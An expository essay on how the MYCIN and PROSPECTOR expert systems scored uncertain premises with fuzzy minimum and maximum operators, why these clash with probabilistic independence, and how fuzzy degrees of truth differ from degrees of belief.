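# Fuzzy "And" and "Or" in Rule-Based Expert Systems and Their Conflict with Probabilistic Independence

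## Rules, degrees of belief and conditional independence

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge collected from human specialists. In the 1970s and 1980s, builders usually wrote that knowledge as rules of the form "if A and B, then H", where A and B are things one can observe or work out and H is a hypothesis, such as the identity of a bacterium. The best-known program of this kind was MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the mid-1970s to diagnose meningitis and blood infections and recommend drugs for them. Medical rules are rarely certain, and often the facts that go into them aren't either. The laboratory may be unsure of A, and B may be the uncertain conclusion of another rule. The builders therefore need a way to decide how much support the rule should give H when A and B are each only probable.

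MYCIN scored A and B separately, then used the lower score for "A and B" and the higher score for "A or B". Both operators come from fuzzy set theory, in which things can belong to a set by degrees. David Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, a reissue of a 1986 paper), objected that these operators violate an assumption of probabilistic independence that the rest of MYCIN's arithmetic needs. His objection depends on what MYCIN's numbers were supposed to mean, which is less obvious than it looks.

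### Rules and premises

The "if" part of a rule is its premise, and the separate statements in the premise are its conditions. Edward Shortliffe gives an example in *Details of the Consultation System*, which describes the program that grew out of his doctoral work. If an organism is gram-positive (as shown by a dye test), is round (a coccus) and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is streptococcus. The 0.7 is the rule's certainty factor, or CF, a number from -1 to 1. An expert supplied it for the case where all three conditions hold.

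A MYCIN premise always joins its conditions with "and". A condition may itself contain an "or", but a rule writer who wants "A or B or C" as the whole premise has to write three rules with the same conclusion.

The program applied its rules by backward chaining. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, retrieved the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal, and treated each unsettled condition in their premises as a new goal. When the rules could not supply an answer, it asked the physician. Uncertainty in a premise could therefore come from earlier rules or from the physician. In a consultation that van Melle reproduces in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the physician names the gastrointestinal tract as the organism's suspected point of entry and attaches a number to show that this is uncertain.

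### Probability, odds and the likelihood ratio

Write p(H) for the probability of a hypothesis before some piece of evidence E comes in, and p(H|E) for its probability afterwards. The first is the prior, the second the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them:

p(H|E) = p(E|H) × p(H) / p(E)

The same formula holds for "not H". Dividing one by the other removes p(E), which is often hard to estimate, and leaves a statement about odds. The odds of H are p(H) / (1 − p(H)), so a probability of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9. In this form the theorem reads:

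posterior odds = [p(E|H) / p(E|not H)] × prior odds

The quantity in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. It separates the strength of the evidence from how common the disease is.

Suppose that out of 1,000 people 100 have a certain disease, and that fever and rash occur as follows.

| | Sick (100) | Well (900) | Everyone (1,000) |
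|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Rash | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Fever and rash | 40 | 9 | 49 |

Half of the sick have a rash, and so do half of the sick who have a fever (40 of 80). Among the well, one in ten has a rash, with or without a fever. Once we know whether a person is sick, learning whether they have a fever does not change the probability of a rash. The two symptoms are therefore conditionally independent, both given the disease and given its absence. They are not independent in the population as a whole, where 14% of people have a rash but 29% of those with a fever do (49 of 170), because a fever makes it more likely that a person is sick.

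Conditional independence simplifies the arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of fever is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 and that of rash is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by both ratios gives 40 to 9, a probability of 0.82, which agrees with the table (40 of the 49 people with both symptoms are sick). The assumption removes the need to count the people who have both symptoms, and it saves more work as symptoms are added. For ten yes-or-no symptoms, a full description takes 1,023 probabilities for the sick and 1,023 for the well, compared with ten for each group under conditional independence.

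*Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), another reissue of a 1980s paper, traces the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In 1878 Peirce proposed taking the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that pieces of evidence add up like weights on a scale.

It matters which kind of independence one assumes. J. Barclay Adams examined this in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a critique of MYCIN first published in 1976. If two findings are independent both within the disease and in the whole population, each multiplies the probability of the disease by a fixed factor, regardless of the other. Suppose the prior is 1/11 and the first finding raises the probability to 8/11. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the second finding can multiply it by at most 11/8, so on its own that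 finding could raise the prior to no more than 0.125. If one finding is decisive, every other independent finding has no diagnostic value. This is medically absurd, and Adams notes that most workers in the field assumed independence only within each disease group.

### Certainty factors as changes in belief

Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan published their definition of the certainty factor in 1975. They built it from two quantities, a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD), each running from 0 to 1:

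MB(H,E) = (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(H)) if E raises the probability of H, and 0 otherwise

MD(H,E) = (p(H) − p(H|E)) / p(H) if E lowers the probability of H, and 0 otherwise

CF(H,E) = MB(H,E) − MD(H,E)

The first fraction is undefined when H is already certain, and the second when H is already impossible, so the measure is defined as 1 in those cases. MB is the share of the doubt about H that the evidence removes. In the example above, fever raises the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.47, which reduces the doubt of 0.90 by 0.37, so MB is 0.37/0.90, or 0.41. A single piece of evidence cannot both raise and lower the same probability, so one of the two measures is always zero. For a single rule, the CF is the other measure, with a minus sign if it is MD.

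A certainty factor defined this way measures how much the evidence changes the probability of H, not the probability itself, so it can rank two hypotheses in the opposite order from their probabilities. In Adams's example, evidence raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9, giving a CF of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and another from 0.2 to 0.8, giving a CF of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The second has the higher CF, but the first is still more probable. Adams counted this as a defect because MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses. In *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter that looks back on the model, the MYCIN team accept the point in part. They write that if the program had needed a single best diagnosis instead of a cluster of leading ones, there would have been reason to doubt it.

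The two readings nearly agree when the prior is small. If p(H) is 0.01 and the evidence raises it to 0.70, the CF is 0.69 / 0.99, or 0.697. Shortliffe and Buchanan pointed this out, and the team used it to justify leaving priors out of the program. That seems fair for the identity of an organism, where there are many candidates and each is improbable at the outset. But MYCIN also used CFs for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an organism is significant, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 0.5.

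I suspect most readers of the original documentation would have come away with the wrong idea.

Shortliffe's own description introduces the CF as a number that "reflects the degree of belief in a hypothesis", a reading that the 1975 definition rules out. According to Heckerman, builders of the early rule base questioned experts using phrases such as "How strongly does E confirm H?", which is about the change in belief, and "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which is about the resulting belief. Horvitz and Heckerman conclude that the experts ended up supplying absolute beliefs where the arithmetic needed changes in belief. Their evidence is a personal communication from Lawrence Fagan, a member of the MYCIN group, so it is first-hand but limited.

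The MYCIN team acknowledge that a rule's CF could reflect the stakes of a decision as well as belief. They increased the weight of *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A low CF could mean either that the effect was small but well established or that the rule writer doubted the rule.

Even a carefully collected CF depends on what else is known, as the fever and rash example shows. Taken alone, rash raises the probability of disease from 0.10 to 0.36, a CF of 0.29. Taken after fever, it raises the probability from 0.47 to 0.82, a CF of 0.65. The CFs differ even though the two symptoms are conditionally independent and the likelihood ratio for rash is 5 both times, but the rule "if rash, then disease" can hold only one CF. Horvitz and Heckerman use a counterexample of this sort to show that the 1975 definition conflicts with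 modularity, the assumption that a rule changes belief by the same amount whatever else is known. To repair this, Heckerman redefined the certainty factor as a function of the likelihood ratio.

### Why the MYCIN group did not use Bayes' theorem

The physicians who supplied the first rules used words like "suggests" and "lends credence to". The group first planned to turn these words into probabilities between 0 and 1 and combine them by Bayes' theorem, as most medical diagnosis programs of the time did.

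Adams, who was sympathetic to probability, agreed that there were seldom enough records to estimate the priors and conditional probabilities accurately, and that even with independence assumptions, most realistic problems required an unmanageable number of estimates. The programs that did use Bayes' theorem used a simplified version nicknamed "idiot Bayes". Heckerman's later overview, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, lists its two assumptions: exactly one hypothesis is true, and the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given each hypothesis. Both were often inaccurate in practice, and the certainty factor was an attempt to do without them. Heckerman argues that the attempt failed, because the functions that combine certainty factors introduce independence assumptions of their own.

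Experts also resisted having their degrees of belief treated as probabilities. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in 1975 that an expert might accept 0.7 as the probability of streptococcus given the three findings, but reject the consequence that the probability of its *not* being streptococcus was 0.3. The expert would object that the findings were evidence for streptococcus and not against it. Certainty factors fit this intuition, since a CF of 0.7 for a hypothesis means a CF of −0.7 for its negation.

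This is a weak argument against probability, though. If the findings raise the probability of streptococcus from 0.05 to 0.7, they are evidence for it, not against it, and the probability that the organism is something else has fallen from 0.95 to 0.3. The expert was objecting to reading a posterior as a measure of evidence, and the likelihood ratio would have met that objection just as well.

The program's builders also wanted to write it one rule at a time. Van Melle describes each rule as a single, modular chunk of medical knowledge that an expert could add, delete or change without drastically affecting the rest. The rule base grew from 200 rules to about 500, and a physician who asked why the program needed some fact could be shown the rule it was using. A table of joint probabilities has none of these advantages, because adding a symptom requires new entries for every combination that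 includes it.

William Clancey, then a student on the project, doubted that uncertain rules could be so self-contained. In February 1976 he wrote to his colleagues that he did not expect that any expert could weight a fact independently of its whole context. Two weak findings might reinforce each other in one patient and make no sense together in another.

Shortliffe also had doubts, and in January 1976 he wrote an internal memo that set out five alternative models and argued for careful consideration of one that would add prior probabilities to the certainty factors on the rules. The group never implemented that model, mainly because MYCIN was already making good decisions. Time was also short, and some members preferred one number per rule to a sounder scheme that would ask experts for two or more.

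## How MYCIN and PROSPECTOR scored an uncertain premise

A laboratory may be sure that an organism is gram-positive and round but only fairly sure that it grows in chains. The streptococcus rule's 0.7 applies only when all three findings are certain, so MYCIN had to reduce it in such cases. Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 paper supplied four functions for making this adjustment and for combining the effects of several rules.

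### The four combining functions

The first function merges rules that support the same hypothesis, which is parallel combination. If one rule supports H on evidence E1 and another supports it on evidence E2, then:

MB(H, E1 and E2) = MB(H,E1) + MB(H,E2) × (1 − MB(H,E1))

When two rules support the same conclusion, the second removes its share of the doubt left by the first. Rules worth 0.5 and 0.4 together leave 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the doubt, so the merged measure of belief (MB) is 0.7, whichever rule is applied first. MYCIN kept a separate running total for the measure of disbelief (MD), which grew by the same formula, and subtracted it from MB at the end. Once either total reached 1, MYCIN set the other to 0.

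The second function scores "A and B", and the third scores "A or B":

MB(A and B, E) = the lower of MB(A,E) and MB(B,E)

MD(A and B, E) = the higher of MD(A,E) and MD(B,E)

MB(A or B, E) = the higher of MB(A,E) and MB(B,E)

MD(A or B, E) = the lower of MD(A,E) and MD(B,E)

The MD rules reverse the MB rules because a reason to doubt either part is a reason to doubt "A and B", whereas "A or B" is doubtful only if both parts are. If A has an MB of 0.8 and an MD of 0.1, and B has an MB of 0.5 and an MD of 0.3, then "A and B" gets an MB of 0.5 and an MD of 0.3, for a CF of 0.2. "A or B" gets an MB of 0.8 and an MD of 0.1, for a CF of 0.7.

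The fourth function is sequential combination, which carries uncertainty from the premise to the conclusion. It multiplies the strength the expert gave the rule by the CF of the premise, or by 0 if that CF is negative. A premise that is probably false therefore does not change the CF of the conclusion.

In the streptococcus rule, the stain and the shape are certain and growth in chains has a CF of 0.6, so the premise gets the minimum, 0.6. Multiplying that by the rule's own CF of 0.7 gives streptococcus a CF of 0.42. If earlier rules had already given streptococcus a CF of 0.5, the first function combines the two values into 0.5 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.71.

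Only the weakest condition affects the score. If the laboratory also became unsure of the shape, and that condition's score fell from 1 to 0.6, the rule would still contribute 0.42.

### Two kinds of "and"

The first two functions are easy to confuse because both deal with things that are true together. Parallel combination scores how strongly two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, jointly support a hypothesis. Scoring a premise means judging how far to believe that two uncertain claims, A and B, both hold. Another supporting rule can therefore only raise a hypothesis's score, while another condition in a premise can only lower the premise's score or leave it unchanged.

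The choice between one rule and two makes a large numerical difference. If two findings each score 0.6, one rule of strength 0.7 that requires both contributes 0.42. Two rules of strength 0.7, each requiring one finding, contribute 0.42 apiece, which combine to 0.66. The program does not check which form the expert meant. The team advised rule writers to put findings that depend on one another into a single premise.

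### What the program actually computed

According to Shortliffe, MYCIN evaluated a premise one condition at a time, keeping the lowest score so far in a variable called TALLY and abandoning the rule as soon as a condition scored 0.2 or less. In his example, the conditions that an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic (able to grow in oxygen) score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so TALLY ends at 0.6. The rule concludes with a CF of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes many gut organisms, so the rule contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to that conclusion.

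This procedure differs slightly from the 1975 functions, which take the minimum of the MBs and the maximum of the MDs and then subtract. The program subtracted first, then took the minimum of the resulting CFs. The two methods agree when the evidence on each condition is all for it or all against it, but they can differ when the evidence is mixed. If A has an MB of 0.9 and an MD of 0.4, and B has an MB of 0.6 and an MD of 0, the functions give "A and B" a CF of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whereas the program gives it 0.5, the smaller of 0.5 and 0.6.

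The most common kind of condition in a MYCIN rule tested whether an attribute had a particular value, and it returned the CF of that value. The kind that tested whether the program had concluded that a value was false also returned a CF. Most other kinds returned only true or false, and MYCIN scored "true" as 1. One of these tested whether a value had a CF of 0.2 or less, so it scored 1 even when MYCIN had no evidence for or against the value. Shortliffe thought the meaning of these conditions did not call for weights.

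The most common condition also involves an implicit maximum. A rule could test whether the site of a culture was on a list, such as the list of normally sterile sites. The program then returned the CF of the best-supported site on the list, which is the score that the third function gives to an "or" of all the sites.

### The 0.2 threshold

The 1975 model has no threshold. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes the 0.2 cut-off as a heuristic for pruning the search, and Shortliffe writes that the team chose the value empirically.

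The main purpose was to save work, and in particular to spare the physician questions. MYCIN reasoned backwards from goals, so after finding a weak first condition it would otherwise have gone on to evaluate the second and third, through further rules or by asking. That effort would be wasted, since the minimum can never exceed the first condition's score. The team also argued that a rule with such a weak premise would hardly affect the conclusion.

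That second argument holds for one rule but less well for many. Ten rules that each contribute 0.1 merge to 0.65. In their chapter, the team plotted how fast the parallel function approaches 1 as rules with equal CFs accumulate, and they described this speed as a limitation of the model for some problems. They considered damping factors as a remedy but never built any, because the problem did not become serious in infectious disease.

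The threshold also makes the score jump. A condition at 0.20 blocks its rule completely, while one at 0.21 lets a rule of strength 0.7 contribute 0.15. Chains of rules reach the threshold quickly because each rule multiplies the certainty of its premise by its own strength. If streptococcus stands at 0.42 and a further rule of strength 0.4 depends on it, that rule's conclusion gets 0.17, which is too weak to satisfy any later rule. People later asked whether individual rules, or rules about rules, should set the threshold case by case, but the team never implemented this.

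### Van Melle's revision

The threshold aggravated another weakness, which was that a single opposing rule could outweigh many supporting ones. Suppose eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 support a hypothesis, giving a merged MB of about 0.999. If one rule of strength 0.8 then fires against the hypothesis, its CF under the original definition is 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. This is just below the threshold, so the program treats the hypothesis as unsupported. The team writes that this behaviour occasionally led MYCIN to incorrect inferences.

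William van Melle changed the definition so that the difference is divided by what the smaller measure leaves over:

CF = (MB − MD) / (1 − the lower of MB and MD)

In the example this gives 0.199 / 0.2, or a little over 0.99. For a single piece of evidence one of the two measures is 0, so the denominator is 1 and nothing changes. The parallel function for two CFs, X and Y, became:

X + Y × (1 − X), if both are positive

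(X + Y) / (1 − the lower of |X| and |Y|), if they have opposite signs

the first formula applied to −X and −Y, with the sign reversed, if both are negative

The formula still gives a score close to zero when the evidence for and against is closely matched. Certainty factors of 0.55 and −0.5, for example, combine to 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

The other motive for the revision was to reduce storage. If a program keeps only a running CF and updates it by simple subtraction, the result depends on the order of the evidence. For example, with two rules at 0.5 and one at −0.5, the running total goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.25 if both supporting rules come first, but from 0.5 to 0 to 0.5 if the opposing rule comes second. The original program avoided this by storing MB and MD separately for every hypothesis. Van Melle's function gives 0.5 in either order, so the program needs to store only one number per hypothesis.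 From about 1977, the revision was used in all systems built with EMYCIN, a version of the program without its medical rules, to which others could add their own.

In *INFERNO*, a RAND Corporation report on inference methods in expert systems, Quinlan (1982) saw MYCIN's separate measures as an answer to the standard complaint that a single probability does not show how much evidence lies on each side. EMYCIN merges the two measures into one number, so the complaint applies again. A CF near 0 might then mean that no evidence has been gathered, or that strong arguments cancel out. The new formula also gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, if one rule proves a hypothesis and another disproves it.

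With MB and MD gone, the reversed rules for disbelief go too, and an "and" is simply the lowest CF.

### An "or" with two answers

MYCIN did not accept "or" as the main connective of a premise, so "if A or B or C, then D" had to be written as three rules. The three rules together are equivalent to the single rule if they conclude with certainty, but splitting an uncertain rule changes the answer.

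Carli Scott, a member of the group, pointed out that a rule writer could get around the restriction by writing an "and" whose only condition was the "or". The same knowledge could therefore be written in two legal forms. Suppose A, B and C have values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule strength is 0.5.

| Form | Calculation | CF of D |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, using the maximum | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
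| Three rules, merged | 1 − (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) | 0.66 |

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this a limitation of the model and says the merged result might be very different from what the expert would have assigned to a single rule. The group noticed the problem in the mid-1970s. The chapter says it would have been easy to let the program accept an "or" as a premise, but nobody did so because a clear need never arose. A footnote adds that adjusting the CFs could make the two forms agree, but that rule writers were unlikely to do this and the difference probably would not matter much in practice.

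The adjustment does not work well, because a strength that makes the two forms agree for one patient makes them disagree for others. For the single rule to give 0.66 in this case, its strength would have to rise from 0.5 to 0.83. A patient for whom only A holds, at 0.8, would then get 0.66 from the single rule and 0.40 from the three separate ones.

The right form depends on what the "or" is for. If A, B and C are interchangeable signs of the same underlying fact, the expert probably wants one rule. According to the chapter, such alternatives are sometimes better understood as a set. If each sign is evidence in its own right, three rules fit better. The rule language encouraged splitting the rule in both cases.

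Nested conditions cause the same problem. Shortliffe lists "A and (B or (C and D))" as an illegal premise and replaces it with two rules, one for "A and B" and one for "A and C and D". When all four conditions hold, both rules fire and A counts twice. If every condition is at 0.8 and each rule has a strength of 0.5, each rule gives 0.40 and the two combine to 0.64, whereas a single rule scored by minimum and maximum would give 0.40.

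### PROSPECTOR's version

SRI International in California developed PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, at about the same time as MYCIN. PROSPECTOR also used the minimum and the maximum, but applied them to probabilities. *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) describes its approach, which took probabilities from experts' judgment, updated them using Bayesian methods and allowed for the inconsistencies such judgments usually contain.

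Every statement in PROSPECTOR starts with a prior probability, and each answer from the user changes some of these probabilities. *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues, 2013, a reissue of a 1986 paper) describes three ways the program handles a conclusion that rests on several pieces of evidence. If the conclusion needs all of them, the program takes the lowest of their updated probabilities as the probability of the premise. If any one of them is enough, it takes the highest. If each has its own effect on the conclusion, it uses an independence rule instead.

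After a minimum or a maximum, the program still has to get from the premise E to the conclusion H. It does so by interpolation. Write p′ for an updated probability. At three points the answer is clear: if E is certainly false, H should have the probability p(H|not E); if nothing has been learned about E, H should stay at its prior p(H); and if E is certainly true, H should have the probability p(H|E). PROSPECTOR draws a straight line between each neighbouring pair of points:

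if p′(E) is at or below p(E): p′(H) = p(H|not E) + p′(E) × (p(H) − p(H|not E)) / p(E)

if p′(E) is above p(E): p′(H) = p(H) + (p′(E) − p(E)) × (p(H|E) − p(H)) / (1 − p(E))

For example, let p(E) be 0.2, p(H|E) be 0.6, p(H|not E) be 0.1 and p(H) be 0.2. If the premise E has two conditions with updated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, E takes the minimum, 0.6, and the probability of H rises to 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.4.

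These four numbers are consistent, since 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 is 0.2, so the two lines join into one. Experts' numbers rarely fit together so well. If the expert had put p(H) at 0.1 and kept the rest, a single straight line from 0.1 to 0.6 would raise H from 0.1 to 0.2 before any evidence arrived. Bending the line at the prior keeps H at 0.1 until then, and the same premise now takes H to 0.35. Quinlan describes the bent line as a way of tolerating inconsistency, because a prior on every statement and two strengths on every link are more numbers than an expert can choose independently. He reports that Duda and colleagues discussed several interpolation schemes, and he thought the choice among them was a matter of taste.

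The premise also needs a suitable prior. If both conditions in the example had a prior of 0.4, their minimum would be 0.4 before the user had answered anything, and the formula would raise the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.3 without any evidence. The builder can avoid this by using the same minimum to set p(E).

PROSPECTOR's independence rule corresponds to MYCIN's parallel combination. PROSPECTOR interpolates for each piece of evidence separately, converts each resulting probability to odds, and divides by the prior odds of the conclusion to get what Yadrick and colleagues call an effective likelihood ratio. It then multiplies the prior odds by all of these ratios. If H has a prior of 0.2 (odds of 0.25), and one piece of evidence would raise it to 0.4 and another to 0.5, the ratios are 2.67 and 4. The final odds are 2.67 × 4 × 0.25 = 2.67, a probability of 0.73. According to the MYCIN team,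 a likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so PROSPECTOR avoids the problem of the CF climbing rapidly towards its ceiling.

When a premise is probably false, MYCIN's fourth function ignores it, whereas PROSPECTOR lowers the conclusion's probability towards p(H|not E). MYCIN's scoring is flat up to the threshold and then jumps, while PROSPECTOR's bends without jumping. The MYCIN team credit Duda and colleagues with examining that discontinuity.

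MYCIN and PROSPECTOR both score an "and" by its lowest-scoring condition, but they can pick different conditions because PROSPECTOR compares probabilities and MYCIN compares changes in probability. Suppose evidence raises the probability of A from 0.01 to 0.30 and that of B from 0.5 to 0.6. PROSPECTOR compares 0.30 with 0.6 and uses A's score. If the CFs follow the 1975 definition, MYCIN compares 0.29 for A with 0.2 for B and uses B's score, which is low enough to block the rule.

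### Why minimum and maximum, and why "fuzzy"

In their 1975 paper, Shortliffe and Buchanan present the minimum and maximum as conventions that the implementation needed, rather than deriving them from their probabilistic definition of MB and MD. A premise needed a score, and the rule that a conjunction is only as credible as its weakest part is easy to explain to a physician, takes little computation, and requires no extra numbers from the expert.

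The same paper discusses fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, but does not base the model on them. The team later took a similar view. For example, when MYCIN asked whether an earlier drug dose had been "adequate", the physician could answer yes with a CF of 0.7. Fuzzy logic would have matched a distribution for what the physician understood by "adequate" against one for what the rule writer understood by it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this an unnecessary layer of detail for the precision the team wanted.

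PROSPECTOR's developers were more willing to link the two formulas to fuzzy set theory. In a 1979 paper on the system, Richard Duda, John Gaschnig and Peter Hart credited the formulas to Zadeh. By 1982 Quinlan was calling them the "fuzzy" formulas, in quotation marks. He described them as the method of PROSPECTOR, a related system called AL/X and many others, and added that MYCIN's calculations "take a similar form". He left Zadeh's own work out of his comparison because it was too different from these systems. The label "fuzzy" fits the formulas but not the meaning of the scores. A MYCIN score of 0.6 for growth in chains expresses how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the organism grows in chains, whereas in fuzzy set theory 0.6 would be the degree to which its growth counts as chain-like.

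## What minimum and maximum mean in fuzzy set theory

Zadeh meant fuzzy sets for classes without sharp edges, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, but a fuzzy set A gives each thing x a grade of membership, A(x), from 0 to 1. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) suggested that 5 might belong to the numbers much greater than 1 with a grade of 0.01, 10 with a grade of 0.2 and 100 with a grade of 0.95, though he conceded that such figures are subjective.

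He extended "not", "and" and "or" to these sets as follows:

(not A)(x) = 1 − A(x)

(A and B)(x) = the lower of A(x) and B(x)

(A or B)(x) = the higher of A(x) and B(x)

Suppose a man is tall to degree 0.6 and young to degree 0.8. Then he is "tall and young" to degree 0.6, "tall or young" to degree 0.8 and "not tall" to degree 0.4. These numbers measure how well each description fits him, not how certain we are about him. Even if we know his height to the millimetre and his date of birth, he is still tall only to degree 0.6.

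Zadeh chose the minimum because he wanted the intersection of two sets to be the largest set contained in both. He counted A as contained in B if nothing has a higher grade in A than in B. Any set contained in both "tall" and "young" can therefore give our man a grade of at most 0.6, and the largest such set gives him exactly 0.6. The union is likewise the smallest set that contains both. The same paper defines an alternative to the minimum, the algebraic product, which would give the man 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

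### The conditions that single out minimum and maximum

Bellman and Giertz (1973), in *On the analytic formalism of the theory of fuzzy sets*, asked which assumptions leave Zadeh's operators as the only possible ones. They treated a grade as the degree to which a statement is true, and assumed that the grade of "S and T" is a function f of the grades of S and T, and that the grade of "S or T" is another function g of the same grades. Methods that make this assumption are called truth-functional. Zimmermann (2001), in *Fuzzy Set Theory and Its Applications*, lists the conditions they placed on f and g. The table below compares each condition with the behaviour of probability, to test whether it is also reasonable for degrees of belief.

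| Condition | Does probability behave this way? |
|---|---|
| The order and grouping of the parts make no difference | Yes |
| "A and (B or C)" scores the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)", and likewise with "and" and "or" exchanged | Yes |
| An "and" never scores above either part, and an "or" never scores below either part | Yes |
| Two fully true parts make a fully true "and", and two fully false parts make a fully false "or" | Yes |
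| A higher score for A means a higher score for "A and A" and for "A or A" | Yes, since both are just A |
| The score of the whole changes smoothly with the scores of the parts, and never falls when one of them rises | No |

The last condition fails because the probabilities of the parts do not determine the probability of the whole. When we toss two fair coins, each has a 0.5 chance of heads, and the chance of two heads is 0.25. If we then learn that the coins landed differently, each still has a 0.5 chance of heads, but the chance of two heads is 0.

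Most of the conditions are therefore reasonable requirements on belief, and the problem is the assumption that f and g exist. If they do exist, the conditions force f to be the minimum and g the maximum. By the second condition, f(x, g(1,1)) equals g(f(x,1), f(x,1)). Since an "or" never scores below its parts, g(1,1) is 1, so f(x,1) = g(f(x,1), f(x,1)). As x goes from 0 to 1, f(x,1) moves continuously from 0 to 1 and takes every value v in between, so g(v,v) = v for every v. The same argument with "and" and "or" exchanged gives f(v,v) = v. Now let v be the lower of two scores x and y. Raising one input of f(v,v) to the higher score cannot lower the result, so f(x,y) is at least v. It also cannot exceed v, because an "and" never scores above its parts. So f is the minimum, and the same reasoning with "and" and "or" exchanged shows that g is the maximum.

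The questionable step is f(v,v) = v. It is right for "A and A", which should be exactly as credible as A. But f takes only the two credibility values as input, so "A and B" must also score v whenever A and B each have credibility v. With one fair coin, "heads and heads" has a probability of 0.5 and "heads and tails" has a probability of 0. With two independent fair coins, "both heads" has a probability of 0.25. The inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 in all three cases, and there is no reason the answer for identical statements should apply to the other two.

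The step is easier to defend for vague descriptions. If a man is tall to degree 0.6 and rich to degree 0.6, it seems acceptable to call him "tall and rich" to degree 0.6, although choosing 0.5 would not be a logical mistake.

### Other fuzzy operators

Fuzzy logicians soon worked with a wider family of operators. A t-norm is a function for "and" that ignores the order and grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and leaves x unchanged when the other input is 1. A t-conorm does the same job for "or", except that it leaves x unchanged when the other input is 0. Each t-norm T has a partner S, given by S(x,y) = 1 − T(1 − x, 1 − y). These are the three most common pairs, applied to the man who is tall to degree 0.6 and young to degree 0.8:

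| Pair | "And" | "Or" | Tall and young | Tall or young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | lower of x and y | higher of x and y | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Product | x × y | x + y − x × y | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative | x + y, or 1 if that is larger | 0.4 | 1 |

The last pair is named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz. MYCIN merged two supporting rules with the "or" paired with the product, so it used t-conorms from two different pairs.

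The minimum is the largest t-norm (Klement et al., 2004), because T(x,y) can be no more than T(x,1), which is x, and by the same reasoning no more than y. It is also the only t-norm for which "A and A" always has the same degree of truth as "A". Under the product, a man who is tall to degree 0.6 is "tall and tall" to degree 0.36.

### Degree of truth and degree of belief

One glass is in plain view and half full. Another is hidden behind a screen and is equally likely to be full or empty. One could assign 0.5 to "the glass is full" in both cases. The visible glass is full to degree 0.5, and looking longer will not change that. For the hidden glass, 0.5 is a degree of belief, and it will become 0 or 1 when someone moves the screen.

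The two meanings differ most clearly for "the glass is full and not full". If A, "the glass is full", has a score of 0.5, then so does "not A", and the minimum gives "A and not A" a score of 0.5. The maximum gives "A or not A" 0.5 as well. These scores are a tolerable way to say that the visible glass is somewhere in between. They are wrong for the hidden glass, which is certain to be either full or empty and cannot be both. The product gives "A and not A" 0.25, and the Łukasiewicz operator gives 0. Zero is correct for the hidden glass, but the Łukasiewicz operator also gives 0 for two heads from two independent fair coins, where the probability is 0.25.

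*IEEE Expert* printed Elkan's article *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994) with a set of responses. In their reply, Christopher de Silva and Yianni Attikiouzel give the example of John Doe, whose aeroplane has crashed and who may or may not have survived. A program that assigns 0.5 to "John Doe is alive" and applies Zadeh's operators must conclude that it is half true that he is both dead and alive. I think this counts against using the operators for belief, as de Silva and Attikiouzel intended, but not against Zadeh's own use of them, since "alive" is hardly a vague term here.

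Zadeh distinguished degrees of membership from probabilities. In his 1965 paper he called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature", and in his encyclopedia article *Theory of Fuzzy Sets* (1977) he illustrated the difference with a small car, the Ford Pinto. The degree of ease with which four passengers fit into the car is 1, but the probability that it is carrying four is 0.1. For five passengers, the degree of ease is 0.7 and the probability is 0.

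### The limit on truth-functional methods

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, argued that fuzzy logic collapses into ordinary two-valued logic. He assumed Zadeh's three operations and added a fourth condition, that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. He then took two ways of writing "if A then B" that are equivalent in classical logic:

not (A and not B)

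B or (not A and not B)

Let A be true to degree 0.2 and B to degree 0.4. "A and not B" gets the lower of 0.2 and 0.6, so "not (A and not B)" gets 0.8. "Not A and not B" gets the lower of 0.8 and 0.6, so "B or (not A and not B)" gets the higher of 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.6. These two statements are equivalent in classical logic, but here they have different degrees. Elkan proved that some clash of this kind occurs unless the degrees of A and B are equal or add up to 1. So if one statement in the system is certainly true, every other statement must have a degree of 0 or 1 to avoid a clash.

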